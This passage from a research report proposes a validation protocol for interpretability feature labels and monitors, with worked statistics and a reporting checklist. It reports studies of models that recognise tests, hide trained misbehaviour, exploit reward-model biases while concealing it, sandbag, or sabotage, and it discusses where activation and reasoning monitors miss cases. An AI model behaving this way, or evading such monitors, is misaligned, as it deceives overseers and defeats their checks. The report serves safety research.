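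Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a similar gap in a test where Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. Their readouts showed awareness of being tested in fewer transcripts than the model's own words did. They sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, which explains some of the misses. But the readouts often showed no awareness even for tokens right next to where the model voiced its suspicion.

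### Suppression

If a model behaves well in a test, researchers may want to know whether it does so only because it has recognised the test. One part of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card covers measuring unspoken awareness of testing, and another covers inhibiting it. Good behaviour with this awareness suppressed is encouraging only if the suppression worked. If the labelled features carry only part of the awareness, suppressing them may leave the rest intact. The experiment therefore needs a separate measure of how much awareness remains.

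The Opus 4.6 audit measured the model's awareness of being tested in two ways, from readouts and from what the model wrote. In nine alignment tests, the auditors subtracted a direction associated with being tested, at increasing strengths. Awareness was already close to zero in six of the tests, so there was little to suppress. In the other three, it fell steadily on both measures.

An intervention can also have an effect that doesn't match its name. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden bad behaviours and had an AI agent try to identify each model's behaviour. One of the agent's tools added an "honesty" direction, calculated from pairs of honest and dishonest responses. Models steered in this direction often confessed to misalignment that they did not have, and the agent succeeded in 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% without the tool. Counting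 confessions alone would have suggested that the intervention made the models more honest. Raters need to know what the model is hiding to tell true confessions from false ones. They should also judge whether the output still makes sense, because a model may stop deceiving people only because it is too damaged to write coherently.

### Monitors and future cases

A monitor has to work on inputs nobody has seen yet, and often on a newer version of the model. *AuditBench* gives some idea of how badly a tool can transfer. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models the behaviours through documents describing them and others through example conversations, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. For models taught from documents with the weaker method, tools that read or change activations raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the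 stronger method, the same tools lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points. A developer who had tested only the first group would have expected the tools to help with the second.

Interest in such monitors is growing because other ways of monitoring models may be getting less effective. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team is concentrating on safety work that could prove useful within 6 to 18 months, partly because outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's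 *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

A backup monitor should be judged by the share of the main monitor's misses that it catches. Suppose the main monitor reads the model's written reasoning and misses 10% of bad actions, while a backup that reads activations catches 60% of bad actions overall. If the two fail independently, together they miss 4%. If the backup catches only 20% of the actions that the main monitor misses because they leave no trace in writing, together they miss 8%, and the backup has added little. A rating study should therefore include cases where the written reasoning looks innocent, which are also the hardest for raters to judge.

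Some monitors don't use feature labels. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking from activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on examples of a behaviour they have already defined, so nobody has to work out afterwards what it responds to. It still depends on correctly sorted training examples, and its sensitivity and transfer need the same tests.

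### Free-text readouts

An SAE label is a single hypothesis that researchers can test on thousands of inputs. Free-text readouts contain new claims for each activation, so there is no fixed label to validate. Raters can only evaluate the method that produces the readouts, one type of claim at a time. For deception, precision is the share of readouts mentioning deception that are correct, and sensitivity is the share of deceptive cases in which the readout mentions it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) takes a similar approach, judging each claim in an explanation separately rather than the explanation as a whole.

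Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their readouts contained many false claims about the input text, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage on Korean historical records, one readout named a particular source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and true claims were more likely to recur at several neighbouring tokens. The team uses both patterns to judge which claims to believe.

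These findings concern claims that people can check against the text. The guide may work less well for claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones that matter for safety. Neighbouring activations are similar and the same tool reads them all, so it could repeat the same mistake at each one.

The training offers limited protection. It rewards a readout if a second model can rebuild the activation from it, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a text can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. The tool also first learns from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The tool might, for example, report what a sensible reader would expect the model to think.

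Human grading can create false confidence. To measure awareness of testing, the team flagged a transcript if an automated grader found awareness in any of 50 readouts. Two of the researchers graded 186 readouts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. This shows that people and the grader interpret the readouts in the same way, but it doesn't show that the readouts are true. Nor is it enough to trust the flags, because if the grader wrongly flagged 3% of readouts without awareness, 78% of transcripts without awareness would contain at least one flag (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). The flag rate on ordinary coding transcripts is much better evidence. Only 4% of them were flagged, which implies an error rate of about 0.1% per readout.

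Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the team tested whether the measure changed when it should. It was higher in tests than in ordinary use, exceeding 5% in 10 of 16 tests, and it fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote prompts to look more realistic. It also rose when they added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations. This is reasonable evidence, but a tool that only recognised exam-like text would pass the first two checks, and in the third the researchers had inserted the signal into the same activations that the measure reads. The team recommends the measure for comparing conditions, not for estimating how strongly a model believes that it is being tested.

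A more direct approach is to build cases with known answers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the small model Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which the model invented a result and didn't admit it, then checked whether readouts from that part of the answer suggested that the model knew the result was invented. One readout referred to "mock license records". This test measures sensitivity, but measuring precision would require matching tasks in which the tool worked and the record was real, to see how often the readouts wrongly suggested that an honest answer was invented. Results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the readout tool.

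In another test, they checked whether a readout could show what caused a model's answer. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had misled it. A judge then tried to determine from the readout alone whether it had. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the changes that helped on other tests made much difference. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. A readout that mentions a hint is therefore weak evidence that the hint caused the answer.

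Rewarding the tool for true claims about the text and penalising it for false ones made its checkable claims more accurate at first, but continuing for longer made its readouts vague and full of hedges. A vague readout is rarely wrong, so precision should always be reported together with sensitivity. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a process that is easier to inspect, which first reconstructs the source text from an activation and then has a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. A rater can compare the reconstruction with the original, but the reconstruction still concerns the text and not the model's intentions.

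### Blind auditing games

Evaluators can also test labels by whether they help someone find a problem. In a blind auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and others try to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model on documents about a fictional Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four human teams discovered this objective. With four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

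Human teams can't play again once they know the answer, so later games use AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent investigate a version of the same model. The agent could find the root cause by talking to the model and reading free-text readouts, without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. An auditor can therefore have accurate labels and still not find the root cause.

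The scoring may have favoured the readouts somewhat. The researchers added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, and tuned the rules on 22 reports until the automated grader matched their own judgments. They didn't describe a separate set of reports for checking the tuned grader. The change was reasonable, since the older rules had undervalued such evidence, but ideally, people who didn't know which tools an agent had used would have graded some new reports.

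*AuditBench* extends the game to 14 behaviours, each in four versions. The agent gets ten guesses, and a run succeeds if any of them is right. The best tools had a second model write many varied prompts for the target, and the most successful of these reached a 58.0% success rate. SAEs gave little benefit overall, though Sheshadri and colleagues describe one case in which they helped. For a model biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without SAEs and 8 of 16 with them, after seeing features related to AI governance. That difference would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison, but this case was picked from many. The model was also one of the 12 the team had used to develop its tools.

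In another case, a good label went unused. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These were relevant clues, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Other games test different parts of the process. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether its pre-deployment audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company openly.

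A win in an auditing game is evidence that the auditors, tools and methods together can find that kind of flaw. It doesn't validate the labels, because a wrong label can still prompt a useful question. An auditor who sees "criticism of governments" on a feature that really responds to legal language may ask about legislation and discover the bias anyway. Auditors also look at very few of the labels in a dictionary, so a win provides no evidence about the rest. If every model in the game has a hidden flaw, the game also can't show how often auditors using the same tools would report a flaw in a harmless model.

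AI agents make it possible to measure what the labels contribute. Researchers could run the same audit with the true labels and with the labels shuffled among features. If the agent succeeded in half of its runs with true labels and a quarter with shuffled ones, about 58 runs in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To test a single label such as "deception", they could swap only that label. If the success rate didn't change, the agent didn't need the label to succeed.

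## A complete protocol, worked through

Suppose a developer has a feature labelled "the speaker is hiding information from the listener" and wants to use it in two ways. If the feature fires on one of its model's replies, staff will read that reply. If it doesn't fire, they will take this as evidence that the model wasn't hiding information. The feature, study and results below are invented to show how the methods in this report would fit together and what resources they would require.

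The protocol is a proposal whose parts come from established practice in medicine or interpretability research. The combination is new, so no laboratory, journal or standards body has adopted it in this form. A survey of their policies would show whether any of them already requires something similar for feature labels.

The costs assume $30 an hour for raters and $100 an hour for researchers:

| Step | Work | Cost |
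|---|---|---|
| Write the claim and what would refute it | 4 researcher hours | $400 |
| Register the plan | 8 researcher hours | $800 |
| Define the concept and pilot it | 16 researcher hours, 6 rater hours | $1,780 |
| Draw and stage the exchanges | 16 researcher hours, $100 of computing | $1,700 |
| Add control features and rival labels | 4 researcher hours | $400 |
| Hide the sources and build the rating screen | 8 researcher hours | $800 |
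| Train five raters | 4 researcher hours, 20 rater hours | $1,000 |
| Judge 960 exchanges | 120 rater hours | $3,600 |
| Test the blinding and settle split votes | 2 researcher hours, 10 rater hours | $500 |
| Analyse | 16 researcher hours | $1,600 |
| Publish | 8 researcher hours | $800 |
| **Total** | | **$13,380** |

### The claim and the registered plan

The claim has to be about a specific population of inputs, here 20,000 exchanges in which one party knows something the other has asked about. None of these exchanges were used to write the label. Hiding information is much more common in them than in ordinary web text, so raters will see enough cases, but the results won't apply to web text in general.

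The researchers then write down what they will measure and what result they will accept:

| Claim | Accept if |
|---|---|
| When the feature fires, the speaker is usually hiding something | The 95% interval for precision lies above 70% |
| The feature rarely misses hiding in staged exchanges | It misses at most 5 of 103 |
| It rarely misses hiding in natural exchanges | The 95% interval for the miss rate lies below 10% |
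| It responds to hiding, not to a related idea | Its activity correlates more strongly with hiding than with either rival label |

A claim can fail in two ways. The study would refute the first claim if the whole interval for precision lay below 70%, and would leave it unproven if the interval ran from 60% to 80%. The developer should commit in the plan to not relying on the label in either case.

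The plan also records how the researchers picked the feature. They searched all 131,000 features of an SAE for the one that best separated 100 pairs of practice exchanges. They used the same pairs to set the activation level that counts as firing, and they will not use those pairs again. They then file the plan with a public registry that dates it and keeps the original version.

Some interpretability researchers already fix their tests in advance. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) set a pass mark and three comparisons before measuring the main results, and marked every later analysis with a dagger. One comparison was meant to test whether features keep their names when researchers retrain an SAE. Li reports that the available annotations named too few features to tell. An author without a fixed plan could have left that out.

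### Defining "hiding"

Raters need a definition that they can apply without guessing at motives. In this study, a speaker hides information if the transcript shows that the speaker knows a fact, the listener has asked for it, and the reply leaves the listener without it and unaware that anything is missing. Borderline examples settle what the wording leaves open:

| Exchange | Hiding? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
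| A car seller, asked about accidents, praises the new tyres and doesn't mention a crash | Yes | The buyer comes away thinking the question is settled |
| A nurse says, "I can't discuss another patient" | No | The listener knows that the nurse is withholding something |
| A host, asked about Saturday, conceals a surprise party | Yes | A kind motive doesn't change what the listener learns |
| A character in a novel keeps quiet about a letter when her brother asks for it | Yes | The speaker can be fictional |
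| A teacher gives a child a simplified answer | No | The answer covers what the child asked |

The nurse is the most important case. Many people would say that she is hiding something, and a model that openly refuses a request does the same thing she does. The researchers could reasonably count refusals as hiding or not, but they have to choose before they know whether the feature fires on refusals.

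Three pilot raters apply the definition to 60 exchanges. If their kappa is below 0.6, the researchers revise the wording and try again with new exchanges. Neither the pilot raters nor the pilot exchanges appear in the main study.

### Choosing the exchanges

The feature fires on 2,000 of the 20,000 exchanges. The researchers sort these by activation strength, divide them into ten equal groups and draw 20 from each. The resulting 200 exchanges cover the whole range of activation, and each counts equally towards precision.

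A cheap language model estimates how likely each of the 18,000 silent exchanges is to contain hiding. The researchers draw 250 from the 2,000 with the highest scores and 250 from the other 16,000. A missed case in the high-scoring group therefore represents 8 exchanges, and one in the low-scoring group represents 64.

The researchers also stage some exchanges, because natural transcripts don't always show what a speaker knew. They give the model a fact and a role, then have someone ask about the fact. In 110 of these exchanges, the role gives the model a reason to keep quiet. Another 60 use the same scenarios with roles in which the model will tell the truth.

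The feature could be responding to an instruction such as "do not reveal this" instead of to the act of hiding. To separate these possibilities, the researchers write half of the hiding scripts without any instruction to keep quiet. In one of these, the model might play a seller who works on commission. Some of the open scripts include a warning about an unrelated secret. The researchers record the feature's activity only on the reply, though the instruction could still influence that activity.

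### Controls, rival labels and the rating screen

Another 50 exchanges come from control features. The researchers take three random directions and two unrelated SAE features, and for each one they draw ten exchanges on which it fires. If hiding were nearly as common in these exchanges as in those where the real feature fires, the real feature's precision would be little evidence for its label.

Raters answer three questions about every exchange, in random order: whether the speaker hides information, whether the speaker says something false, and whether anyone mentions a secret. The first is the label being tested, and the other two are alternatives. A feature for talk about secrets would fire on many cases of hiding, and only a direct comparison of the labels would show that "hides information" was the wrong one. Asking all three questions also helps conceal from raters which label the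 study is testing.

The screen shows every exchange in the same format, with the background facts above it. It doesn't show whether the feature fired, how the researchers chose the exchange, whether they staged it, or what other raters answered. Raters can also answer "cannot tell". The researchers plan to count this as "no" in the main analysis, then repeat the analysis counting it as "yes".

### Judging and testing the blinding

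The five raters come from outside the laboratory. After four hours of training on practice exchanges, each rates all 960 exchanges alone, including 40 repeats used to check the rater's consistency. At a minute and a half per exchange, this takes 24 one-hour sessions.

A majority decides each verdict unless the vote is three to two. Such a close vote could easily have gone the other way, so three new raters decide the case, whichever way the vote went and whether or not the feature fired. Rechecking only the apparent misses would remove errors that count against the feature and keep those that favour it.

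At the end, each of the five raters guesses which of the three questions was the real one. If four or five guess correctly, which would happen by random guessing less than 5% of the time, the researchers report that the hypothesis probably leaked. The raters also guess which of 40 exchanges the researchers staged.

### How many misses to allow

The researchers want to show that the feature misses at most 10% of cases. If its true miss rate were exactly 10%, the probability of no misses in *n* cases would be 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 29 cases (4.7%). Finding no misses in 29 cases is therefore enough to put the one-sided 95% upper limit below 10%. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% on each side, so it requires 36 cases with no misses.

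Such a small test rejects many good features. One that misses only 3% of cases would get through 29 without a miss just 41% of the time. A larger test can tolerate some misses and still show the same thing:

| Cases of hiding | Misses allowed | Chance that a feature missing 3% passes | Misses allowed if 5% of the cases are rater mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 41% | 0 |
| 46 | 1 | 60% | 2 |
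| 61 | 2 | 72% | 4 |
| 103 | 5 | 91% | 8 |

The last column allows for raters who see hiding where there is none. A good feature stays silent on these exchanges, and the study wrongly counts each one as a miss. If a share *f* of the supposed cases are mistakes, the highest acceptable rate of apparent misses rises from 10% to

*f* + (1 − *f*) × 10%

which is 14.5% when *f* is 5%. Without the allowance, a perfect feature would pass the 103-case test only 59% of the time. With it, the figure is 93%.

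The allowance can also be too generous. If only 2% of the cases were mistakes, a feature with a true miss rate of nearly 13% would have an apparent rate of 14.5%. The researchers should therefore use a low estimate of the raters' error rate and register it in advance.

The staged part of this study avoids most of the problem. An exchange counts as a case of hiding only if the script gave the model a reason to hide the fact and the raters agree that the model hid it. Few mistakes will pass both checks, so the study can keep the stricter limit of five. The researchers use the first 103 confirmed cases in a random order fixed beforehand. If fewer than 103 qualify, they stage more exchanges before looking at the feature's activity.

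These counts are valid only if every case had the same chance of selection. The natural silent exchanges had unequal chances, so that part of the study needs a weighted estimate with its own interval.

### A rule fixed in advance

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether AI models use the scan when they report a disease. The researchers digitally erased the lesions from 219 images and asked nine commercial models whether the finding was there. The models still reported it on 41% to 62% of the images.

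This result is damning only if the erased lesions were really gone, so the team had two specialists check. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist each read 212 images, including 36 in which the study's main editing tool had erased a lesion. The set also contained images with intact lesions, images without lesions, and images edited outside the lesion. The readers knew that the study involved edited images, but not which ones had been edited or what the models had answered. The team had decided beforehand to accept the erasures only if the exact 95% interval for the rate at which readers still reported the finding had an upper end of at most 10%. With 36 images, this required that readers report the finding in none of them.

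They reported it on 16, and the paper states that the erasures did not meet the criterion. These results are interim because more radiologists are still reading. The round closes when two radiologists have finished or on January 10, 2027, so the team cannot wait for a better answer.

The criterion should have allowed for reader error. The same specialists reported a finding on 5 of 36 images that had never shown a lesion, and at that error rate even perfect erasures would have passed less than one time in 200. But reader error can't explain the whole failure. The gap between 16 of 36 and 5 of 36 is about 31 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 50, so many of the erasures probably did leave something visible. The right allowance also depends on the readers. In an earlier round, two trainee physicians reported a finding on 23 of 64 readings of lesion-free images.

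Gurram and colleagues tested the blinding by asking the specialists whether each image had been edited. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the specialists scored 0.64 and 0.68, so they detected edits somewhat better than by guessing. But the radiologist scored only 0.53 at telling erased lesions from edits made elsewhere, the distinction that could have biased the answers.

The study's record of its own decisions is also worth copying. Its supplement lists the rule for each planned test, the rule's date and the outcome, including 17 alternative training designs that all failed. It also discloses that an early look at the radiologist's answers was unplanned. One limit is that the plan is in the team's own public repository, not an independent registry. Another is that two of the four readers who have finished are also authors, though they read without seeing the image labels.

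### Reading the results

Suppose the raters of the hiding feature reach these verdicts:

| Exchanges | Count |
|---|---|
| Natural, feature active: hiding present | 166 of 200 |
| Natural, feature silent, high-scoring: hiding present | 10 of 250 |
| Natural, feature silent, low-scoring: hiding present | 1 of 250 |
| Staged hiding: feature silent | 4 of 103 |
| Staged, fact disclosed: feature active | 9 of 60 |
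| Picked by control features: hiding present | 5 of 50 |

Precision is 83%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 88% if we count only the variation between exchanges. If the five raters' individual precision estimates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, including that variation widens the interval to about 76% to 90%. In practice, researchers get such an interval by repeatedly resampling both raters and exchanges. The whole interval is above 70%, so the developer can treat the feature as a useful alarm. Hiding appeared in only 10% of the control features' exchanges, about the same rate as in the whole population.

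The feature also passes the staged test, with four misses against a limit of five. It fires on 96% of the replies that hide the fact and 15% of those that disclose it. A feature that responded only to the scenario would fire equally often on both.

In the natural exchanges, the feature's 166 correct detections stand for 1,660. The ten high-scoring misses stand for 80 and the single low-scoring miss for 64, a total of 144. The estimated miss rate is 144 / (1,660 + 144), or 8%. But the interval is wide, from roughly 4% to 21%, mainly because the single low-scoring miss accounts for almost half of the estimated misses. The study therefore hasn't shown that the miss rate is below 10%.

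Reading more low-scoring exchanges would help. Even if the raters had found no hiding among the 250, there could still have been up to about 230 missed cases among all 16,000. If they had read 590 and found none, that upper limit would have been about 100.

The natural counts give a correlation of 0.86 between the feature's firing and hiding. Suppose the correlation is 0.45 for talk of secrets and 0.30 for false statements, and the intervals for the differences exclude zero. The label then fits the feature's firing better than either alternative. Staff can use the feature to choose replies to read, but they can't assume a reply hides nothing because the feature didn't fire. If the developer wants to try again, it has to register a new study with new exchanges, and it can't relax the limit for this one.

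The developer should publish all 4,800 individual ratings, the scripts, the definition and the split votes. If some exchanges are private, it can publish the ratings without the text. It should also report every label it tested, because a feature that misses exactly 10% of cases has nearly a 5% chance of passing the staged test. Among 20 such features, about one will pass by luck.

### A reporting checklist

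Medical journals have checklists for this kind of study. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report on the accuracy of a diagnostic test should include. The 2015 version added the study's hypotheses, because authors without a specific hypothesis can more easily present their results as favourable. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended the list to AI, with 18 new or modified items.

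Most of the items carry over to feature labels:

| What a label study should report | STARD 2015 item | STARD-AI item |
|---|---|---|
| What people will use the label for, and who will use it | 3 | 3, 15d |
| The hypotheses | 4 | 4 |
| Whether the researchers planned the study before recording activations and judgments | 5 | 5 |
| Which inputs were eligible, where they came from, and whether the sample was random | 6–9 | 7–11 |
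| The model, layer, SAE and training run | 10a | 13, 15a, 15b |
| The definition of the concept, and why the researchers chose it | 10b, 11 | 16a, 16b |
| The activation threshold and voting rule, and whether the plan fixed them | 12a, 12b | 15c, 16c |
| What the raters could see | 13b | 17b |
| The raters' background and experience | – | 12 |
| How the analysis treated "cannot tell" and missing answers | 15, 16 | 19, 20 |
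| The planned sample size and the reason for it | 18 | 22 |
| A diagram from the features searched to the inputs judged | 19 | 24 |
| The mix of strong and weak activations, and of easy and hard silent inputs | 21a, 21b | 26a, 26b |
| How the test inputs differ from those in actual use | – | 28, 29 |
| The four counts, and each measure with its interval | 23, 24 | 30, 31 |
| Sources of bias and limits on generalising | 26 | 33 |
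| The registration, full protocol and funding | 28–30 | 36–38 |
| Commercial interests, data and code | – | 39, 40a |

Some STARD items barely apply to feature labels. For example, the checklist includes the time between the test and the diagnosis because a disease can progress in between, but a feature's activation on a saved text won't change unless the model or the SAE does.

A report can include every item and still describe a poor study. Medical reviewers judge quality with a separate tool called QUADAS. *The accuracy of diagnostic indicators for coeliac disease* quotes a question from its second version: "If a threshold was used, was it pre-specified?" Reviewers using that version also check whether those who judged the test and those who judged the disease worked without knowing each other's results. The University of Bristol lists four areas in which reviewers assess bias with the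 current version: participants, index test, target condition and analysis. For labels, these become the inputs, the feature, the concept and the analysis.

That version, *Quadas-3* (2026), has reviewers describe an ideal study first and then judge each estimate separately instead of giving the study one grade. This suits labels well. In the hiding study, a single grade would be misleading because precision is estimated from a simple sample of 200, while the natural miss rate depends heavily on a single exchange.

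Publishing a checklist doesn't ensure that people follow it. Bossuyt and colleagues report that papers included only 1.4 more items on average after the original STARD checklist came out in 2003. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found an average of 19.7 of the 30 items in 74 ultrasound studies. Making the list compulsory may help more. The journal *Radiology* did so, and according to *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy?*, the share of its papers that stated objectives and hypotheses rose from 31% in 2015 to 59% in 2019. That comparison covers only 66 papers, and other things may also have changed in those years. The ultrasound review credited all 74 studies with stating objectives and hypotheses, so the two reviews probably applied that item differently.

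Authors also tend to skip the checklist items that would limit their freedom. One research team left the boxes for sample size, registration and protocol empty when it filled in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for its own study.

### Cost and delay

At $13,380 per label, the full protocol is expensive, so it is only for the few labels that support a safety claim. For those, the cost is small compared with that of training or releasing a model. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, paid only 72 cents for each label they tested, but their raters glanced at photographs for 0.4 cents each, whereas reading an exchange about hidden information costs 75 cents.

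Later labels would also take less work to evaluate. The raters in this study have already marked where speakers say something false and where they mention secrets, so the developer can use the same marks to score features labeled as representing either one. It would only have to add exchanges on which those features fire.

The delay is a more serious objection. The judging alone takes 12 working days at two sessions a day, and the whole study would probably take five or six weeks. A developer that has to decide sooner could stage 29 exchanges and have three trained raters confirm them in an afternoon. A feature passes if it fires on all 29. Failing because of a single miss is only weak evidence against a feature, since most features with a 3% miss rate would fail too.

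### Concepts that people can't judge

Some labels describe things raters can't see, such as what a model intends. If trained raters still disagree after the researchers revise the definition, the study should stop at the pilot, which costs about $3,000. The developer can then narrow the label to something visible. "The speaker is hiding information" is itself a narrower version of "the speaker intends to deceive".

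Other concepts require expert raters. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that raters from the general public may favour simple labels over ones that need specialist knowledge. Labels for a feature that represents errors in chemical synthesis need to be rated by chemists, who would cost several times as much per hour.

If no one can judge a concept reliably, researchers may still be able to build cases with known answers. If they can't, the label may still be right, but a safety claim shouldn't depend on it.

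### Labels about effects on output

Some labels describe what a feature makes a model write, not what activates it. Oikarinen and colleagues say these labels need different methods, and most of this protocol would have to change. Raters would compare two replies to the same prompt, one with the feature turned up and one without, and say which reply hides more. The replies would appear in random order, with no sign of which one had the feature turned up.

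With 100 prompts, raters would have to pick the altered reply at least 59 times to beat guessing at the 5% level. As with suppression, the researchers would need to turn up a random feature for comparison, changing the activations by the same amount, and raters would also judge whether each reply makes sense. The registration, definition, training and crossed design would stay the same.

### Dictionaries that change with each training run

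Retraining an SAE with a different random start produces different features, so a validated label may not fit any feature in the new SAE. Li tested this in vision models by removing a feature from one SAE, removing its closest match from another, and comparing the effects on the model's output. The two removals had nearly the same effect for 12% of pairs in one setting, 41% in another and 70% in a third, but never for randomly matched pairs. Evaluators therefore can't simply reassign a label to the most similar feature in the new SAE.

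Li also found a way to screen the matches with little compute, by comparing what the two features add to the activations at the layer where the SAE operates. This screen mispredicted the result of the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs. It is unknown whether it works as well for language models, and the same label may not fit both features even if their effects match.

The raters' marks remain valid after retraining because they judged the exchanges, not the feature. The developer can compute the new feature's activity on the same exchanges in minutes and score it against the existing marks. It will still need a new sample of exchanges on which the new feature fires, because it used the old feature to choose the old sample. It should also keep some marked exchanges in reserve to test whichever new feature it chooses.

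A new version of the language model is a bigger change. It may hide information in different ways, so the developer should stage new exchanges with it.

### A lighter version for exploratory work

A researcher who is looking for ideas needs much less. They write down the label and a one-sentence definition, then draw 20 active inputs, two from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 silent ones. A cheap model chooses half of the silent inputs as likely to contain the concept, and the other half are drawn at random. Two colleagues who didn't write the label mark all 40 in mixed order without seeing the activations. The marking takes each colleague about an hour, and the whole test costs around $400, including the researcher's time.

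If they find the concept in 18 of the 20 active inputs, precision is probably above 70%. There are too few silent inputs to estimate a miss rate, but several misses among them would be a clear warning. The researcher can publish the counts beside the label, mark the label as exploratory, and wait to run the full protocol until someone wants to rely on it.
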